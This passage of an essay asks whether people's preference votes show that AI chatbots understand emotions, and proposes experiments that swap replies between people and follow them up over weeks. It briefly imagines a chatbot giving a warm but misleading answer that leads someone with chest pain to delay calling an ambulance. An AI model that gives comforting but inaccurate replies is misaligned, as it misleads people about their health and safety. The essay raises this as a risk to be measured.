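Shi and colleagues tested the automatic warmth measure that the Oxford team had used, and it picked the reply that people judged more empathetic in only 31 per cent of pairs. People evidently look for more than a friendly tone when they judge empathy. The measure may still work for warmth, since the Oxford team had also asked people to confirm that the trained models sounded warmer.

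### What a preference can show about understanding

Barrett objects to face tests mainly because a scowl has no fixed meaning. A preference vote doesn't require one, since nobody has to decide whether the student who failed the test is ashamed or frightened. Two students can prefer different replies without either being wrong. In this respect, the votes fit the theory of constructed emotion better than a test with one correct label does.

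But a vote can't show that the model understood what either student felt, because general sympathy suits a wide range of feelings. GPT-4.5's reply would read equally well to someone who was ashamed, worried about losing a scholarship, or afraid of telling their parents. Third-party voters also have to imagine what the person feels, and will probably imagine a typical feeling, such as grief in the message about the missing cat.

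Researchers could measure how much understanding contributes to the ratings by swapping replies. Suppose 100 people each describe a recent failure, and a model writes a reply to each. The researchers pair each person's reply with one written for someone who had a similar failure, and correct factual details in the borrowed reply, such as the subject of a failed exam, so that these don't lower its rating. Each person then rates both replies without knowing which is their own. If people's own replies average 5.8 out of 7 and the borrowed ones 5.6, most of the rating comes from sympathy that would suit almost anyone. If the borrowed replies average only 3.5, the model has probably picked up something particular about each person.

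### Whether being helped is enough

Some psychologists would judge empathy by its effect on the recipient instead of looking for understanding. On this recipient-focused view, which Wenger and colleagues describe, what matters is whether people feel cared for and get what they need, wherever the words come from. A frightened person who feels calmer after talking to a chatbot may not care whether the model identified their fear. Chatbots also don't get tired, and they are available to people who have nobody else to ask.

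This is a good defence of the helping claim, and it doesn't depend on any theory of emotion. But a preference vote only partly measures help. Comfort can be all a person needs after a bad day, while someone with chest pain who is comforted by a warm but misleading answer about coughing may delay calling an ambulance.

Testing the functional view would require following people after the conversation. Researchers could randomly assign them to a model that wins votes or to a less popular but more accurate one, and record how much they like the replies. A few weeks later, they could measure distress and loneliness, and ask whether people had acted on the advice, whether they regretted it, and whether they still held any false belief they had stated in the conversation. They should also ask whether people were spending less time with friends, because a pleasant chatbot could replace other support.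 For medical conversations, the University of Leicester's *AI is beating doctors at empathy* calls for research on patients' outcomes, missed diagnoses and inappropriate advice.

Useful outcomes to measure for the student who failed the test would include their mood a week later, whether they had asked anyone for help, and the result of the resit. If students whose model gave the replies they liked best also did better on these measures, votes would be a reasonable indicator of help and easy to collect. If those students felt better that evening but studied less and failed again, votes would be a poor guide to which model to give them.
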